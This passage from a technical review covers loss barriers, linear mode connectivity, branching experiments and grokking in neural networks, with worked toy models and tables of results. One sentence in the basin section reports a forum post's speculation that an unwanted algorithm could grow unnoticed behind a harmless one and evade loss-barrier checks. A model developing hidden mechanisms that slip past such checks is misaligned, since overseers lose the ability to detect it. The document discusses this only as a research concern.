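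| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general circuit formed well before the test loss fell. During the second phase the network came to rely on it for the training examples, but remnants of memorisation still caused errors on new pairs. The test loss fell suddenly when weight decay removed those remnants. By the circuit definition, the mechanism changed over thousands of epochs while the training loss stayed flat.

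This is strong evidence against the idea that the network had to pass through higher loss to get from one solution to the other. It is weaker evidence about loss barriers, because training can follow a curved path along which the loss never rises, even if there is a barrier on the straight line between the two checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues did not measure the loss on that line. Their circuit also runs through several layers, so the proof about the last layer does not settle whether there was a barrier. And because their measures rely on the frequencies of the finished network, they can track only a circuit that is still in use at the end of training.

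Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the general circuit replaces the memorising one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit is quick to learn, but it needs larger weights as it stores more examples. A general circuit is slower to learn, but the weights it needs don't grow with the number of examples. Once both exist, the network can keep its training loss low with smaller weights by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. This difference in efficiency pushes the network towards the general circuit, and the two-feature network had no equivalent push.

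Their simplest model treats each circuit as a fixed table of answers and adds the two together:

logits = w_G · (general circuit's logits) + w_M · (memorising circuit's logits).

Both circuits are right on the training data, but on new data the memorising circuit is confidently wrong. With two classes, the training margin is w_G + w_M and the test margin is w_G − w_M. If the weights (w_G, w_M) move in a straight line from (0, 4) to (4, 0), the training margin stays at 4 while the test margin rises steadily from −4 to 4. Test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent when the test margin passes zero. The logits change linearly along this path, so neither the training loss nor the test loss has a barrier. A real change of mechanism could therefore cause an abrupt transition in a network without producing a loss barrier.

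Whether this happens in a deeper network depends on where the weights change. In their simulations, Varma and colleagues made w_G and w_M each the product of two smaller weights. If both factors change at once, the halfway network has the same weakness as the one with u = v = (1, 1). They also point out that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases by c multiplies its output by c^κ. If one circuit fades out through all κ layers while a separate one fades in, each has only 1/2^κ of its full strength at the midpoint. Together they have half the original strength in a two-layer network and a quarter in a three-layer one. Parallel circuits can therefore produce a barrier, particularly in deep networks with modest margins.

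The simulations showed grokking only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues also drew two new predictions from the theory and tested them on addition modulo 113. In one test, they took networks that had generalised and continued training them on a small part of the data. Below a critical amount of data, the networks went back to memorising and their test accuracy collapsed. This threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Training could therefore move a network from the general circuit back to the memorising one, which would be surprising if a high loss barrier blocked every path between them.

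They also trained 200 networks on amounts of data near the threshold, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. At least six ended with middling test accuracy long after they had fitted the training data, and one of these reached 83 per cent. These networks probably contain a lasting mixture of both circuits. If so, a blend of two mechanisms can function as a network, at least when training has had time to fit them together. The theory is incomplete, since it depends on weight decay and other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay.

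New circuits might form out of old ones instead of growing separately. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested that a network gradually merges many narrow circuits into fewer general ones, because a circuit that handles more training examples gets more reinforcement. In one illustration, a single attention head that handles two examples replaces two heads that each memorised one. Such merging would change the weights that recognise an input at the same time as the weights that produce the answer, so the proof about the last layer would not apply and a barrier would be more likely. For modular addition, the later analysis by Nanda and colleagues supports separate growth, because the memorising parts faded after the general circuit had formed.

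### What counts as a basin

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the modular addition results to criticise a common picture of grokking, in which the network memorises the data, moves around the bottom of a memorising basin and eventually happens to find a path to the general algorithm. According to the post, the network builds both algorithms from near the start, and the visible shape of the loss reflects only the one that currently determines the network's answers. The post suggests picturing two basins added together. In a space with many dimensions, gradient descent can move down both at once, even if only the wider one is noticeable.

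The timing is slightly overstated, because the key frequencies played no part until about epoch 1,400 of the main run. The post also speculates that an unwanted algorithm could build up unnoticed behind a harmless one in the same way. Searching for loss barriers would be a poor safeguard against this, since the hidden circuit could grow without raising the loss.

One commenter replied that the results do not contradict the picture of separate basins. In this view, all points in a basin implement exactly the same algorithm, with the same intermediate steps, and are related by internal symmetries. The network enters a new basin each time it adds or removes an elementary piece of circuitry. It would pass through dozens of basins or more between fitting the training data and grokking.

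The disagreement is partly about the word "basin". In the post, a basin is a visible dip in the loss, while for the commenter it is a set of weights that share an algorithm. By the commenter's definition, a loss barrier doesn't show whether two networks are in different basins. Checkpoints 2 and 3 of the two-feature network are in different basins although the loss between them is perfectly flat. Two reordered copies of one network are in the same basin, because a symmetry relates them, although there may be a high barrier on the line between them. This definition also makes it true by definition that every new piece of circuitry leads to a new basin, so no measurement of the loss could refute that claim.

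Defining a basin as a region of linearly connected networks is closer to the post's definition. It leaves open the factual question of whether a network's loss has to rise when it acquires a new circuit. The flat training loss in the modular addition run suggests that the loss did not rise along the route training took.

Another commenter objected that, in experiments by Lubana et al. and Juneja et al., networks share a basin only if they generalise in similar ways. Someone pointed out in reply that these experiments concern straight paths between networks, and that curved low-loss paths can join networks with different mechanisms. The objection still applies to straight paths, because the post shows that two algorithms can coexist in one network, not that the networks before and after grokking are linearly connected.

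### From untrained to trained weights

Training from scratch is an even larger change, because an untrained network has random weights and no useful mechanism, yet the line from the untrained network to the trained one can have no barrier. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss along this line for seven kinds of model, including image classifiers and a language model. In most of them, the loss fell smoothly all the way. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they sampled 200 points along the line and another 200 in the first and last hundredth of it, and still found no small bumps.

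Exceptions were reported from the start. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had a wide but shallow barrier near its initial weights, possibly because those weights were too large. A generative model had a second minimum, with high error, on the line between its checkpoints, but training had passed that minimum at some distance.

The single unit with the loss (1 − w₁w₂)² reproduces the smooth fall. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss is (1 − t²)², which falls from 1 to 0, slowly at first. Because of the slow start, the weighted score, which is the largest gap between the loss and the weighted average of the endpoint losses, is about 0.13. The line therefore has no barrier only in the sense that the loss never rises.

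*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* defines this sense precisely. A path is Δ-monotonic if the loss never rises by Δ or more between an earlier point and a later one. A path with a bump of height 0.2 is therefore not Δ-monotonic for Δ = 0.1, wherever the bump occurs.

Some later results agree with the original pattern. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) examines networks that learn to solve differential equations. The loss fell steadily in all 60 runs, ten for each combination of two kinds of loss and three scales of starting weights.

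Larger image classifiers behave differently. On the long plateaus that Frankle found, the error also stays at the level of random guessing, and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet it stays there until the very end of the line. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves for a simplified model that the loss first stays on a plateau and later falls steadily. Early on the line, the biases dominate the output and the weights have almost no effect, because scaling the weights of r layers by α multiplies their joint effect by α^r, while scaling a bias in the last layer by α multiplies its effect only by α. With three layers, the network halfway along the line has half of its final bias but only an eighth of the weights' final effect.

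These lines are weaker evidence than the two-feature network that one working mechanism can replace another without a barrier, because they start at an untrained classifier. That classifier already performs at chance, so the networks along the line have little accuracy to lose. On the ImageNet line, almost every blend of the two networks is useless, but a score that counts only rises above the starting loss can still be zero.

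## Branching experiments and the point at which the outcome of training is settled

Barriers between checkpoints of one run describe the path that run took, whereas a branching experiment tests which outcomes are still possible from a given checkpoint. Researchers copy a checkpoint, train the copies under different random noise, and measure the barrier between the finished networks. Copies made at the start of training usually finish with a barrier between them, while copies made later finish without one. According to the usual interpretation, summarized in *Model Merging* (2026), the outcome of training is confined to a fixed, linearly connected region once the barriers vanish.

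When a run settles into one region, it may have acquired its mechanism at that moment. But it may also have become too stable for noise to push it into a different region, whatever mechanism it has or later acquires.

### How to find the point

Researchers repeat the experiment for many values of k, the training step at which they copy the checkpoint, and plot the final barrier against k. The copies should differ only in noise. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), each branch resumes with the saved weights and the optimiser's saved running averages. It then shuffles the remaining text in blocks, so both branches have seen the same text in a different order whenever the researchers compare them.

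The barrier is plotted against k but measured at the end of training. A drop at k = 2,000 means that noise after step 2,000 no longer determines which region the run ends in. It doesn't mean that the network's mechanism changed at that step.

The network with two linear units that read the same feature illustrates the difference. Each unit starts with two equal, tiny positive weights. Gradient descent multiplies the weights of both units by the same factor at each step, so it preserves their ratio. Noise can easily change this ratio while the weights are tiny, but hardly at all once they have grown. Siblings copied at the start can therefore finish near different solutions, one near A, which uses the first unit, and another near B, which uses the second, with a barrier of about 0.109 between them. Siblings copied later finish in almost the same place. The barrier drops as k increases, even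 though every sibling reads the same feature in the same way.

### When image classifiers settle

Frankle and colleagues, who called this procedure instability analysis, counted a network as stable from the value of k at which the barrier fell below their threshold of 2 percentage points. LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, was stable from the start. In four larger networks, siblings copied at step 0 had barriers so high that the blends between them did no better than random guessing. All four became stable well before the end of training:

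| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

These points come from test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k the researchers tried.

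Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could lower the barrier by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full length of a training run regardless of k, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

The networks still had a lot to learn when they became stable. The two CIFAR-10 networks were closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones. Copies made at that point and trained separately finished more than half as far apart as a network moves in the whole of training, so the final weights were still far from decided. Even so, there was no barrier between the trained copies, and every set of weights on the line between them reached full test accuracy.

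The final answers were not settled by the stable point either. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that two siblings classified differently. In the full networks, siblings copied before the stable point disagreed about as often as siblings copied after it. If siblings began to share a mechanism only at the stable point, one would expect those copied after it to disagree less. This test is rough, because networks with the same mechanism can still differ on borderline images.

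Pruned networks gave a different result. The researchers kept only the 16.8 per cent of ResNet-20's weights that were largest at the end of training and reset these to their values at step k. Siblings from step 0 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images, half the maximum that their error rates allowed. Siblings from step 1,000, by which time the pruned network was stable, disagreed on about 350, or 21 per cent of the maximum. Across the networks in the study, the heavily pruned versions matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. A drop in sibling barriers can, but need not, coincide with a real change in what the finished networks do.

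### A search for an internal change at the same moment

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the branching experiment while tracking changes inside the network. In ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, the barrier fell to nearly zero for copies made after two or three epochs. Their main internal measure was the tangent kernel, which assigns a value to every pair of examples:

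κ(x, x′) = J(x) · J(x′)ᵀ.

J(x) measures how the network's outputs on an example x respond to a small change in each weight. The kernel therefore shows how strongly a training step on x′ would change the network's outputs on x. In effect, it describes which examples the network treats as related.

The kernel changed quickly at first, then slowed as the sibling barrier fell. This is the best evidence that a network reorganises itself while the outcome of its training is being settled. But many quantities change fast early in training and slowly afterwards, so the kernel's slowdown and the fall in the barrier may not be directly connected.

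The kernel also kept changing slowly and steadily after the barriers had gone, and the later changes were useful. Fort and colleagues stopped ordinary training at various epochs and continued with a linearised copy of the network, whose kernel is fixed. This copy can recombine features the network has already learned but can't learn new ones. By epoch 3 or 4, the learned kernel gave at most a third of the error rate of the untrained network's kernel. It didn't match a network trained in the ordinary way for all 200 epochs until somewhere between epochs 30 and 90. So the network kept learning useful features for at least ten times as long as the barriers took to vanish.

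Unlike Frankle and colleagues, Fort and colleagues found that siblings copied later agreed more often on test images, and that agreement kept rising with k after the barrier had reached zero. Fort and colleagues scaled the number of disagreements by the number expected if the two networks made independent errors, whereas Frankle and colleagues used the raw count, which may explain part of the conflict. Neither result shows agreement changing only when the barriers disappear.

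### A change to a single weight

Ordinary training noise is an imprecise probe, because its size changes during training along with the network's sensitivity to it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues controlled the size directly. They gave both copies exactly the same batches and image distortions, and disturbed the weights of one copy once, at step t:

θ′ₜ = θₜ + σ · ε.

They scaled ε to match the overall size of the network's random starting weights, so σ = 0.01 is a disturbance of about 1 per cent. Its direction came either from the gradient on one extra batch of examples or from random numbers. With σ = 0, the two copies stayed identical throughout training, so any difference that appeared with a larger σ must have come from the disturbance.

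For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.01 per cent at the start of training led to a high barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then disturbed fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight by this amount was enough to produce a high barrier. The change was much smaller than the differences that hardware introduces between supposedly identical runs.

The sensitivity faded quickly. The same small disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied after only 0.5 per cent of training. After half of training, only a disturbance of about 10 per cent still produced a barrier. The point at which the outcome is settled therefore depends on the size of the disturbance. Frankle and colleagues located it for ordinary training noise, which has a stronger effect than a single disturbance. When Kwok and colleagues scaled their disturbance to match one step of training noise,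 it produced lower barriers than letting the copies train under different noise from then on.

Kwok and colleagues also asked whether the siblings were different or had the same neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons by weight matching did not lower the barriers at all. They argue that neuron order is therefore unlikely to be the cause, since weight matching does lower the barriers between networks with different starting weights. They acknowledge that a better method might succeed, and Sharma and colleagues had already found a case in which one did.

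Kwok and colleagues also compared internal activity at the output of the last block of layers, using Angular CKA, which doesn't depend on finding the right order. It measures how differently two networks represent the same images, from 0 for matching representations to π/2 for unrelated ones. Siblings with higher barriers between them also had more different representations, so the barriers were not just an effect of how the weights were arranged. But siblings with no barrier still had an Angular CKA above zero, and the measure can't show whether two networks rely on different features of the image or represent the same features differently.

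### Fine-tuning from earlier and later checkpoints

Pre-trained image classifiers were much more stable. In one experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. From a late checkpoint, a disturbance of 0.001 per cent at the start of fine-tuning left the siblings 39.4 units apart in weight space, and one of 1 per cent left them 40.4 apart. The barrier rounded to 0.00 in both cases, so the siblings stayed linearly connected although even the tiny disturbance drove their weights far apart.

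Longer pre-training does not always lower the barriers between fine-tuned siblings, though it should if networks simply settled more firmly the longer they trained. Kwok and colleagues tested this on MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published pre-training checkpoints, by fine-tuning the checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million on five language tasks. The barriers were highest for the last checkpoint in QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE, where it decides whether one text implies another. The table shows test accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

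| Pre-training steps | QNLI before | QNLI after | RTE before | RTE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 54% | 84% | 53% | 64% |
| 200,000 | 52% | 89% | 53% | 64% |
| 2,000,000 | 44% | 91% | 47% | 66% |

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the last checkpoint may have overfitted its pre-training text and become fragile. They cite its low accuracy before fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence, because both tasks have two labels and all the models scored close to chance at that stage. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint gave the most accurate models on both tasks, though it was also the checkpoint whose siblings a disturbance could most easily separate.

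Later checkpoints also gave higher barriers in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. A vision transformer given an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as a version without it.

A low barrier between fine-tuned siblings is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has finished forming its mechanisms. These experiments also can't show when the outcome of pre-training was settled, because the copies separated only during fine-tuning on a new task. Finding that out would require branching the pre-training run and comparing the finished language models.

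### Why the barriers disappear

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, examine whether barriers vanish because a network's gradients stop changing. Suppose that J(x) stays constant after step k. The network's output is then a linear function of its weights:

f(θ) = f(θₖ) + J(x) · (θ − θₖ).

For two siblings with weights θ₀ and θ₁, it follows that

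f((1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁) = (1 − t) · f(θ₀) + t · f(θ₁).

Blending the siblings' weights has the same effect as blending their outputs. If the outputs are logits and the loss is cross-entropy, the proof for networks that differ only in their last layer also applies, so there can be no barrier.

A network whose gradients stay constant can still change its mechanism by shifting its reliance from one existing feature to another, as the two-feature network did when only its last layer changed. All the siblings could make the same shift, and the barrier between them would then be zero whether they separated before or after it.

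Jeffares and colleagues tested whether the barriers vanish because the gradients stabilise. Using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they measured how much the gradients changed over the epoch after each checkpoint. The barriers disappeared at about the time the gradients became more stable, most noticeably in the output layer, but gradients in other layers kept changing. A network pre-trained on photographs of house numbers had much lower barriers, and most of its gradients settled earlier, yet the gradients in its normalisation layers changed more than those in a network trained from scratch. The researchers conclude that stable gradients can't fully explain why the barriers vanish.

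A simpler account uses only distance and curvature. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, expand the loss around each finished sibling, where its gradient is zero. At the midpoint this gives

barrier ≈ ⅛ · c · d²,

where d is the distance between the siblings and c is the average of the loss's curvature at the two ends, measured along the line between them. With c = 0.5 and d = 4 the predicted barrier is 1, and halving the distance cuts it to 0.25. The predictions were roughly right for ResNet-20, although its siblings were far enough apart for the neglected terms to matter. The formula contains no term for mechanism, but a difference in mechanism could still affect c or d. Frankle and colleagues found that the distance between siblings of full networks shrank smoothly as k increased, with no break at the stable point, so distance alone is unlikely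 to explain the loss of the barrier.

Singh and colleagues also measured the barrier while the siblings were still training. An error barrier appeared within 10 to 20 epochs between siblings copied at epoch 1 or 2, and it lasted until the end of training. Siblings copied at epoch 15 had only a small barrier between them. The early siblings had therefore separated long before they finished learning, when any final mechanism may still have been incomplete.

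Other researchers attribute stability to weaker noise. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* reports that siblings are more likely to stay connected with larger batches and lower learning rates, both of which reduce the noise. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a kind of freezing in which the network stops hopping between valleys as training reaches flatter regions of the loss, where the noise in SGD is weaker.

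Weaker noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kwok and colleagues kept the size of their disturbance fixed, and its effect still fell sharply in the first 0.5 per cent of training. The learning rate was rising throughout that period, which on its own would increase the noise in each step.

The choice of optimiser can also create a barrier. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained linear networks on handwritten digits. These networks have several layers but no nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, so they can only compute a weighted sum of the pixels for each class. Siblings with eight layers had a barrier of 0.06 percentage points in test error when trained with SGD, but about 74 points when trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With four layers, Adam gave a barrier of 0.07 points at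 a learning rate of 0.001 and 48 points at 0.005. All the networks were more than 90 per cent accurate. The siblings may have weighted the pixels somewhat differently, but they could not have used different kinds of computation.

### Confinement without a loss barrier

The outcome may keep narrowing after the loss barrier has gone. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that curvature can confine a network even where the loss is flat. Their simplest model is a valley with the loss

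L(x, y) = ½ · g(y) · x².

Here y is the position along the valley floor, x is the distance up its walls and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. The loss on the floor is zero everywhere. Noise of strength T keeps pushing the network up the walls, and the average value of x² is T/g(y). The average force along the valley is therefore

−½ · g′(y) · T/g(y),

which pushes the network towards places where the walls are less steep. The effect is the same as if the floor had a height of ½ · T · ln g(y). (Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the ½, which changes the strength of the force but not its direction.) In the long run, the network spends half as much time at a point where the walls are four times as steep. If the same happens in 20 independent directions at once, the fraction falls to about one in a million.

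To test whether noise in SGD pushes real networks toward flatter regions, researchers built curved low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. The loss along these paths was no higher than at the ends, but the curvature was higher in the middle. They then started SGD partway along a path and moved the network back onto the path every 15 steps. The network drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. It drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise causes the drift.

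Di Carlo and colleagues also ran a branching experiment with ResNet-20. As the siblings shared more epochs, the loss barrier between them shrank quickly, but a bump in curvature on the same line lasted longer. A larger network, ResNet-110, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100. For both loss and curvature, Di Carlo and colleagues divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. These ratios are hard to compare because a loss close to zero makes its ratio very large. They measured the drift only on curved paths between separately trained networks, so the idea that the bump keeps siblings apart is still an inference. If it does, two siblings with no loss barrier between them may still be unlikely to reach each other's weights.

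### A drop in barriers at the same time as a transition

Suppose a run goes through a transition at step s, and siblings copied from about step k onwards have no barrier between them. If k is much smaller than s, the run's region was already settled before the transition, and the sibling barriers may not reveal the transition. If k is much larger than s, noise could still send the network to different regions after the transition, perhaps to equivalent solutions in different neurons.

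When k and s coincide, the transition may have fixed the mechanism. Testing this requires comparing the mechanisms of siblings copied before and after the drop, for example with counterfactual datasets. If the earlier siblings rely on different features and the later ones all rely on the same features, the drop marks when the mechanism was fixed. If all the siblings rely on the same features, the run was probably settling into one version of a solution it already had. None of these branching studies made that comparison. The closest they came was measuring disagreements on test images and differences in internal activity, which don't identify the features a network uses.

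Early training could make a mechanism inevitable long before the network starts to use it, so finding that a network is committed to one mechanism would not establish when it built that mechanism. To date the change, researchers need to measure the checkpoints themselves, for example with the restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues tracked during grokking.

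## What barriers and low-loss regions show about grokking

In grokking, the training loss is low in both the memorising and the generalising state. If every path between the two states passed through higher loss, the network could be trapped during the long plateau before generalisation. If some path stays at low loss, the delay needs another explanation, such as slow movement through a region where the loss is nearly flat.

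The most direct straight-line test would measure the training loss along the line between a checkpoint on the plateau and a checkpoint of the same run after generalisation. No published study appears to report the height of this barrier. Researchers have instead plotted the loss along similar lines, compared sibling runs, searched for curved paths, and drawn conclusions from how the weights move.

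### The closest measurement within one run

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. From successive checkpoints, they plotted the loss in the direction of the weights that the same run had just after grokking. When they trained on 30 per cent of the data, they saw two minima of the training loss, only one of which also minimised the loss on held-out examples. They concluded that the network memorises in one minimum and groks when it leaves it.

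The loss must rise between two separate minima on a line, but Notsawo and colleagues do not report how high it rises. Their line also differs from the linear path between the checkpoints, because it starts at the memorising checkpoint but generally misses the generalising one. This is because they used filter normalisation, a plotting method that rescales each neuron's part of the direction to the length of that neuron's own weights. A neuron whose weights change by half their length then reaches its final weights at position 0.5 on the line, while one whose weights change by twice their length reaches them at position 2.

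When a network passes over the top of a ridge, the loss should curve downwards in its direction of travel. In the same study, Notsawo and colleagues estimated this curvature throughout training and found significant negative values only during slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the loss followed by a recovery. If the network crosses a barrier, it probably does so during one of these spikes. But when the researchers capped the size of the gradient, which made the spikes smaller, the network still generalised, though later.

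### Siblings with a pulse of weight decay

Lin and Wang measured barriers in a very large number of grokking runs, but between siblings. Besides the parity task, they used modular addition and sparse parity, in which the network is given 50 bits and predicts whether the sum of three particular bits is odd. Every training step used all the training examples, so there was no sampling noise, and siblings could differ only because of what the researchers did to them.

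From a saved state on the plateau, Lin and Wang trained ten copies of the network with slightly stronger or weaker weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored the usual value and let training continue. The changes ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 in either direction, compared with usual values of 5.0 for parity, 1.5 for sparse parity and 2.0 for addition. In the parity task, weight decay alone multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.001 × 5 = 0.995 at each step. The largest increase would shrink the weights by a further 12 per cent over the 500 epochs if nothing opposed it. Lin and Wang started a new set of copies every 25 epochs. Their main analysis covers 70 original runs, 23,926 starting points and 239,260 copies.

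They compared when each branch and the original run first reached 95 per cent test accuracy. They also measured the test-loss barrier between each branch and the original run at those moments, so that both endpoints were equally accurate.

In one parity run, pulses before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on timing. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, pulses of stronger weight decay brought generalisation forward and pulses of weaker weight decay delayed it, with larger changes having larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance then, and did not reach 90 per cent for about another 4,000 epochs. The barriers dropped towards zero at around the time the effects became consistent. After that, a pulse could still change when the network generalised, but it rarely sent the network to a solution on the other side of a barrier. Barriers also declined in the other two tasks, but there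 they were low well before the effects on timing became consistent.

To check whether the barriers fell only because later branches had less time to drift apart, Lin and Wang compared pulses at the onset of the orderly effects with pulses 500 epochs earlier in three parity runs. They followed the resulting branches for several thousand epochs and projected the directions in which the weights moved onto two dimensions. The branches from the earlier pulses moved away from the original run's course, while those from the later pulses largely followed it. This makes lack of time an unlikely explanation, though a two-dimensional projection can hide differences in other dimensions.

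The parity runs came from the roughly one in ten that grokked cleanly, and the sparse parity runs were 24 out of 508. This selection is less of a concern because the addition runs, which were simply the first 16 seeds, gave the most consistent results. Branches that had not reached 95 per cent accuracy by epoch 40,000 have no recorded barrier. If early pulses kept more branches from reaching that accuracy, leaving those branches out makes the early barriers look lower than they should, so the omission can't explain the decline in barriers.

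Every line in this study connects two networks that have generalised. The low barriers therefore show that, before its test accuracy rose, the run was already bound to end in one region of generalising solutions. They don't show whether a barrier separates that region from the weights on the plateau, because all the late branches could cross the same barrier and still end up close together. The saved states could be used to test this by measuring the barrier between a plateau checkpoint and the 95 per cent checkpoint of the same run, but Lin and Wang report only barriers between siblings.

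### Why the choice of loss matters

Lin and Wang repeated the experiment with another kind of regularisation, an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training objective. The task was addition modulo 97, and the pulses changed the penalty's strength by 15 to 75 per cent. Here they measured barriers in both training and test loss. The training-loss barriers were high for early pulses and fell late in the plateau, while the test-loss barriers stayed close to zero almost throughout.

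Suppose two siblings share a general circuit that contributes 3 to the margin on every example. Each also has a leftover memorising circuit of strength 2, but in different neurons. On training examples both circuits favour the correct answer, so each sibling's margin is 3 + 2 = 5. On unseen examples the memorising circuit favours the wrong answer, so the margin is 3 − 2 = 1. Halfway between the siblings, each memorising circuit's weights are halved in both of its layers, which leaves it with a quarter of its strength. The two memorising circuits together then have strength 1 instead of 2, so the margin falls to 4 on training examples and rises to 2 on unseen ones.

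| | Either sibling | Halfway between them |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on training examples | 5 | 4 |
| Training loss | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Margin on unseen examples | 1 | 2 |
| Test loss | 0.313 | 0.127 |

The training loss has a barrier of about 0.011, but the test loss drops midway between the siblings because blending removes part of what caused their errors. Lin and Wang did not test whether this happened in the L1 runs, but it would be consistent with the image classifiers mentioned earlier, which had a barrier only on the training data.

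Gradient descent does not use the test loss, so only a barrier in the training objective could hold a network on the plateau. A test-loss barrier shows whether the networks between two solutions would generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) mapped the training and test losses for an algorithmic task and found that they differed most where the weights were large and the training loss was low. In that region, the test loss depended strongly on how the network represented its inputs, while the training loss depended on it only weakly. Lin and Wang report only test-loss barriers for their weight-decay experiments, so a training-loss barrier could have separated the siblings there for longer than the published barriers suggest.

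### Curved paths between networks that solve the task

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, looked for curved paths instead. They trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 from different starting weights. To join each pair, they moved one network towards the other a layer at a time, retraining along the way to keep the loss low. Along the path, loss on the complete addition table stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85 per cent. Ten repetitions gave similar results. The researchers conjecture that all weight settings with a loss below 0.0015 on the complete table form one connected region.

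Every network on these paths solves the whole table, so the paths give no information about where memorising networks lie. Tian and colleagues point out that a network with low loss on the whole table also has low loss on the training half. This is roughly right, since an average loss of 0.0015 on the table allows at most about 0.003 on either half. The region of low training loss therefore contains the region of low loss on the table, but it also includes the memorising networks. Those networks could be connected to the smaller region or lie in separate regions, and the conjecture would be true in either case.

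They also found a path between two networks trained on half of the table for x^y modulo 97. These networks had probably memorised their training data, because networks generalised on that function mainly at larger moduli. So there are paths between networks that solve the whole task and a path between two that probably memorised, but none from a network that memorised to one that generalised.

The researchers' own grokking run is better evidence for such a route. Its training accuracy reached 100 per cent at about epoch 1,000, with a training loss of about 0.002. By the time validation accuracy approached 99 per cent, the training loss had fallen to about 0.0002. Apart from some brief spikes, the loss stayed low as the run moved from memorising to generalising weights. A straight line between those two sets of weights could still cross a barrier.

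Tian and colleagues explain grokking by the overlap between two regions of weight space. Weights in the training region give low loss on the training half of the data, and weights in the validation region give low loss on the validation half. Tian and colleagues call the regions misaligned if much of the training region lies outside the validation region. A network whose weights enter the training region outside the overlap has memorised the training data, and it groks if its weights later drift into the overlap. They consider misalignment the root cause of grokking, and think settings such as the learning rate and weight decay only influence the path the weights take.

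Part of this is true by definition. A network on the plateau has a low training loss and a high validation loss, so it must lie in the first region and outside the second. To explain anything, the account needs a measure of misalignment that doesn't depend on seeing networks memorise. Measuring the volumes of the regions would take too much computation, so Tian and colleagues used two substitutes. First, they trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and counted how many led to memorisation, but this count is close to the behaviour they wanted to explain. Then they trained networks to fit one half of the data while getting the other half wrong. The networks did this easily on the smallest dataset but could fit neither half of the largest, and the researchers concede that the task may have become too hard to train.

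In their most striking experiment, Tian and colleagues changed only how they split the data. Since a + b = b + a, a network trained on 3 + 5 has in effect been trained on 5 + 3 too, and a random split often puts one in the training half and the other in the validation half. Tian and colleagues kept each such pair in the same half, with 4,705 examples in one half and 4,704 in the other. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten seeds they tried, each with a different split.

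This result also has a simpler explanation, which the researchers partly adopt. With a random half of the table, the network sees at least one order of 74.7 per cent of the pairs. With mirror images kept together it sees only 50.0 per cent, about as many as with a random 30 per cent of the table. This share, the coverage, predicted the outcome well:

| Split | Coverage | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 45% of the table for training | 69.5% | Yes |
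| Random, 40% for training | 63.7% | Not complete |
| 60% of mirror images kept together | 68.0% | Yes |
| 70% of mirror images kept together | 64.8% | Not complete |

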